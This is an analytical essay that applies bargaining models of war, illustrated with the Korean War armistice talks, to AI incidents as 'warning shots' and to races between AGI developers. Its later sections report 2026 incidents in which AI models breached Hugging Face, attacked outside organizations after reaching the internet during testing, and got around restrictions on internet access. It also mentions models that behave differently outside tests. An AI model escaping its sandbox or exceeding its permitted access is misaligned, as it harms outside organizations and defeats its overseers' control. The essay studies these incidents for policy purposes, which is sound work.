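Min's *The “Talking War” in Korea* compares the fighting and the talks in the Korean War, which left unusually detailed records of both. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. The United Nations Command, led by the United States, at first aimed only to restore the prewar border. In September its landing at Incheon went far better than expected, and it decided to eliminate the North Korean government. Good news did raise the winner's demands here, but in Fey's model a higher demand after good news usually comes with a lower risk of war, because the opponent is probably weak. In Korea the higher demand brought the UN forces toward the Chinese border, and more than 300,000 Chinese troops drove them back.

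By June 1951 the front in Korea had settled close to the original border, and leaders on both sides had privately concluded that neither could win outright. Their agreement about the likely result did not end the war, which went on for two more years while negotiators met more than 700 times.

Min thinks the talks probably began too early, because outside pressure pushed the two sides to negotiate before they had a common view of how the war would go. Both could still hope to improve their position by fighting. This explanation is plausible, but it also shows how hard the theory is to test. Without a separate measure of what the two sides expected, one can always explain a continuing war by saying that they had not yet learned enough.

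Across all the wars in Min's data, talks brought about by outside pressure ended the war about one time in seven, compared with one in three for talks the warring states sought themselves. This supports Min's general point about outside pressure but not his reading of Korea, because his dataset classes the Korean talks as ones the warring states sought themselves.

The long delay before the talks fits Fearon's argument better. In December 1950, with UN forces in retreat, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and the diplomat George Kennan argued against seeking a ceasefire because the Communist side would take it as a plea for peace on any terms. In June 1951 Mao Zedong wrote that China should wait for the other side to ask first. The two sides agreed to talks only after a Soviet diplomat suggested a ceasefire in a radio broadcast, so neither had to appear to ask. Neither trusted the other to stop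 shooting during the talks, so they agreed to keep fighting while they negotiated.

Min used text-analysis software to rate how sincere each delegation's statements were over the two years of talks, and compared the ratings with daily military reports. The delegations went back and forth between detailed discussion of an armistice and long stretches of accusation and propaganda, rather than moving steadily toward agreement. Both tended to negotiate more seriously when recent fighting had favored one side, and became more obstructive when it had been indecisive.

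This is better evidence that battles affect bargaining than a count of battle days, because it tracks which side was winning. It also suggests one reason Ramsay's measure might miss the effect, since the two sides may learn very little from a hundred days of indecisive fighting. But the delegates chose their words to influence the enemy and the public, so a serious tone is weak evidence of what their governments expected. The losing side may have revised its estimate of how the war would go, or it may just have wanted the losses to stop.

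## What could an AI warning shot teach, and to whom?

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining model of war to a conflict between people and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace human labor across much of the economy. Goldstein considers AI systems that are about as powerful as people and whose goals conflict with people's. He thinks the two sides would have unusual trouble agreeing on a deal, partly because they would disagree about who would win. An AI system's score on a multiple-choice test does not translate into a chance of winning a war, and no such war has happened. Many people might also assume that AI systems will always obey, and so put humanity's chance of victory at 100 percent.

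Commitment problems would also make deals harder to reach. AI systems could gain power quickly, so people could not trust them to keep a deal made today. Some deals would themselves shift power. AI systems that accepted an off switch would be weaker in every later dispute, like a state that gives up a strategic hill.

Goldstein treats war as a costly lottery, which leaves no room for learning during the fighting. Goldstein cites Wagner's article only for the difference between total and limited war. Goldstein's remedies for poor information include better tests of what AI systems can do, research into how they work internally, and war games, all of which would supply the information before a war.

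The model also gives reasons to worry about war between states competing to build advanced AI. Satellites can find a rival's data centers but can't show what its models can do. A state that got far enough ahead might be able to break any promise it had made, which gives its rivals a reason to attack first. More openness could reduce uncertainty about capabilities but increase the risk of such an attack, because a state that learned how far behind it was might be more inclined to strike. This argument, like Goldstein's, explains how a war could start. It doesn't depend on Wagner's claim that fighting reveals information, and it doesn't address whether a warning shot could do the same.

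### Who knows, and who sees

In most of the war models, the hidden fact is the enemy's strength, which the enemy knows. With AI, it is less clear who knows the hidden fact. A rival may know how capable its own AI models are, and a developer may know about failures that outsiders haven't heard of. If an AI system behaves well in tests but differently elsewhere, even its developer may not know about the difference. And perhaps nobody knows yet how dangerous future AI models will be.

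Developers are sometimes surprised by their own models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

If a developer knows the answer, a government can demand documents or send inspectors. If nobody knows, there is no one to question or to screen with offers, so people have to learn from events alone, as the two sides do in Smith and Stam's model.

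Both armies can usually see who won a battle, whereas an AI incident may be visible only to the developer. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had attacked three organizations after reaching the internet during testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Two of the three organizations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, according to the Beijing newspaper 北京商报 (*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026). A developer that expects disclosure to bring regulation has a reason to keep quiet or play an incident down, so its embarrassing admissions are more believable than its reassurances.

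Battles are noisy evidence because the better army can lose, and AI incidents are noisy partly because people can disagree about what caused them. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system after an independent testing company misconfigured a test, according to Rep. Lieu's office, in *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). One observer could conclude that the testing company had been careless, while another could reply that a careless test shows what the model does when it gets the chance.

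Armies can also fight several battles over the same question. Small AI incidents recur too, but developers fix what went wrong and train new models, so the next incident involves a different system. A year with few reported incidents could mean that the danger was small, that the fixes worked or that nobody noticed the failures. If abilities sometimes jump suddenly, as Goldstein expects, last year's evidence may be a poor guide to this year's models.

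### Two governments and one incident

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. One government puts the chance that advanced AI poses a grave danger at 5 percent, and another puts it at 50 percent. Both think that a certain kind of incident is four times as likely if the danger is real. Under Bayes' rule, each incident multiplies both governments' odds by four:

| Incidents so far | Skeptical government | Worried government | Gap in percentage points |
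|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 50% | 45 |
| 1 | 17% | 80% | 63 |
| 2 | 46% | 94% | 48 |
| 3 | 77% | 98% | 21 |
| 5 | 98% | 99.9% | 2 |

The first incident pushes the governments further apart, although both read it the same way and become more worried. It takes three incidents to bring the gap between them below where it started. Fey found something similar in war, where news from a skirmish can make a deal less likely in the short run.

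The table assumes that the incidents are independent. If all five come from the same faulty test setup, they may give the governments little more evidence than one would. Periods without incidents are also evidence. Suppose the chance of an incident in a given year is 40 percent if the danger is real and 10 percent if it is not. A first year without an incident would lower the two estimates from 5 and 50 percent to about 3 and 40 percent.

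The skeptical government might instead think such incidents are equally likely either way, perhaps because all new software goes wrong. It would then stay at 5 percent after any number of incidents, while the worried government approached certainty. This disagreement is deeper than the one in Smith and Stam's model, where the two sides start from different beliefs but agree on what each battle means. More incidents of the same kind can't resolve it, because the governments would first need evidence about what causes them.

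### Would greater fear slow a race?

Even if both governments came to believe in the danger, they might not slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025, revised 2026) models a race between two players to deploy AGI. The winner takes the whole prize, but if the AGI is unsafe, both suffer the same disaster.

Suppose the prize is worth 60, deploying costs 10, and there is an even chance that the AGI is safe. Each player would lose 100 in a disaster. The player that deploys first can expect −30 (30 from the prize, minus 50 for the disaster and 10 for deployment). The other player can expect −50, because it faces the same disaster with no chance of the prize. Both would do better if nobody deployed. But a player that expects the other to deploy can expect to do 20 better by going first.

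Now suppose a warning shot convinces both players that a disaster would cost 200. The expected results fall to −80 and −100, and going first is still better by 20. If π is the chance that the AGI is safe, *V* the prize and *I* the cost of deployment, then:

*gain from going first* = π*V* − *I*

The size of the disaster cancels out because both players suffer it no matter which one deploys. Tan concludes that a warning shot alone won't slow the race.

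A warning shot could even speed up the race if each player thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. A player that fears disaster more would then have more reason to go first rather than leave the decision to its rival. Suppose each player gives its own AGI a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's 40 percent. Going first is worth 30 more than going second if a disaster would mean a loss of 100, and 40 more if it would mean a loss of 200.

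Tan's conclusion depends on what the warning shot teaches, because the formula includes the chance that the AGI is safe but not the size of the disaster. If an incident convinced both players that any AGI they could build soon had only a 10 percent chance of being safe, the prize would be worth 6 on average, less than the 10 it costs to deploy, and neither would want to go first. This effect is weak when the prize is enormous compared with the cost, which is how Tan sees AGI. With a prize of 1,000, a 10 percent chance would be worth 100 on average, still well above the cost of deploying.

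Tan thinks a warning shot could work by leading governments to change the payoffs of racing. They could make developers post a large deposit and lose it if they deploy without a safety certificate. Only the developer that deploys would lose money, so the penalty would reduce the incentive to deploy. Governments could also require the winner to share the prize. In Tan's model, an equal split removes the reason to race.

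Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a more hopeful result. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. When AGI arrives, they bear a shared cost unless both chose the baseline pace.

Suppose arriving first is worth 100 and arriving second is worth 20. Two countries moving at the same pace have equal chances of being first, while a country that speeds up alone has a 75 percent chance. If both hold back, each can expect 60. A country that speeds up alone can expect 80 minus the shared cost. If that cost is 10, speeding up alone is worth 70, so both speed up and each ends up with 50. If the cost is 30, speeding up alone is worth only 50, so neither country has a reason to do it. A warning shot that raised both countries' estimates of the cost from 10 to 30 would make restraint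 stable.

But it would not guarantee restraint. If the other country is already speeding up, the shared cost applies whatever the first country does. With a cost of 30, holding back is then worth 10 and speeding up is worth 30. The cost cancels out for the same reason as in Tan's model, so speeding up is the better choice in both models when a rival is racing. But Abraham and colleagues let both countries choose at the start, so the rival might hold back, whereas Tan assumes that the race is under way and that the rival will deploy if it can.

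The better assumption depends on what each side can see of the other. A warning shot may teach both countries that racing is dangerous, but it doesn't show either that the other has slowed down. Abraham and colleagues argue that to cooperate, the United States and China would also need ways to share information and check that each was keeping its commitments. A public incident has an advantage over secret evidence because each government knows that the other has seen it too.

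Abraham and colleagues also assume that the two countries see the risk alike. The two governments in the earlier example don't, but they may not need to agree on the risk to choose restraint. Suppose the shared loss from speeding up is 60 if the danger is real and zero if it is not. Restraint then becomes stable for a government once it thinks the chance of danger is above one in three. After one incident, the skeptical government puts the chance at 17 percent and still wants to speed up. After two, it puts the chance at 46 percent and the worried government puts it at 94 percent. Their estimates are further apart than at the start, but both now prefer restraint if the other joins in, much as two sides in a war can accept a peace settlement while disagreeing about the facts.

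An accident could also change the race directly. Abraham and colleagues note that faster development might cause minor accidents and a public backlash that stalls progress, which would make speed less of an advantage. They leave this out of their model.

### What people did after real accidents

Three nuclear power accidents had very different consequences. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released very little radiation, but about 140,000 people left the area. The United States tightened its rules for training operators and planning for emergencies, and the nuclear industry set up its own body to inspect plants. Other governments asked for reports and reviewed their own plants, but they did not negotiate a treaty.

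The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 spread radioactive material across much of Europe. The Soviet government tried to hide the accident, but two days later workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. Within five months, governments had negotiated two conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency, one on notifying other countries of an accident and one on helping after it.

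The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but produced only a nonbinding action plan, so severity alone doesn't explain the response. Chernobyl had harmed many countries and exposed a specific gap, since no treaty had obliged the Soviet Union to warn its neighbors. An agency with members from both Cold War blocs was ready to draft one. By 2011 that gap no longer existed. Three cases can't show which of these conditions mattered most. Promising to report accidents is also easier than giving up a lead in a race, so even Chernobyl is limited evidence that a warning shot would bring restraint.

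The AI incidents of 2026 changed at least one developer's behavior. In August, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that the company had paused some training for two weeks and that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) was still on hold. Anthropic, however, cited a 186-page risk report and said at the time that it did not need to pause while its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

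On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). The pause lasted until 1 October. Later in October, OpenAI said it would no longer allow frontier models to access the internet during training (Campbell, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, 2026).

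OpenAI paused without waiting for its rivals, which is some evidence that competition doesn't always prevent restraint. But the pauses lasted two weeks or less, and Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that neither company was stopping. Such short pauses are a weak test of Tan's model, which concerns the final decision to deploy AGI for an enormous prize.

Governments moved more slowly. The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against the developers of such models on 2 August. The office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which Stanciuc reports could lead to fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales. A spokesperson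 said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission already had a law and an office to enforce it, as the nuclear agency already had its experts in 1986. But the Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers incidents during testing.

One view is that warning shots teach only people who are prepared to interpret them. The two governments show why this is plausible. A government changes its estimate of the danger after an incident only if it already has some idea of how likely such an incident would be if the danger were real and if it weren't. If it works this out afterward, it can always choose the interpretation that suits it. An observer can guard against this by deciding in advance what an event would mean and what to do about it. OpenAI adopted a small version of this in August. Fortune (2026) reports that staff have 30 minutes to establish that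 a monitoring alert is a false alarm, or they must immediately pause the training run or evaluation.
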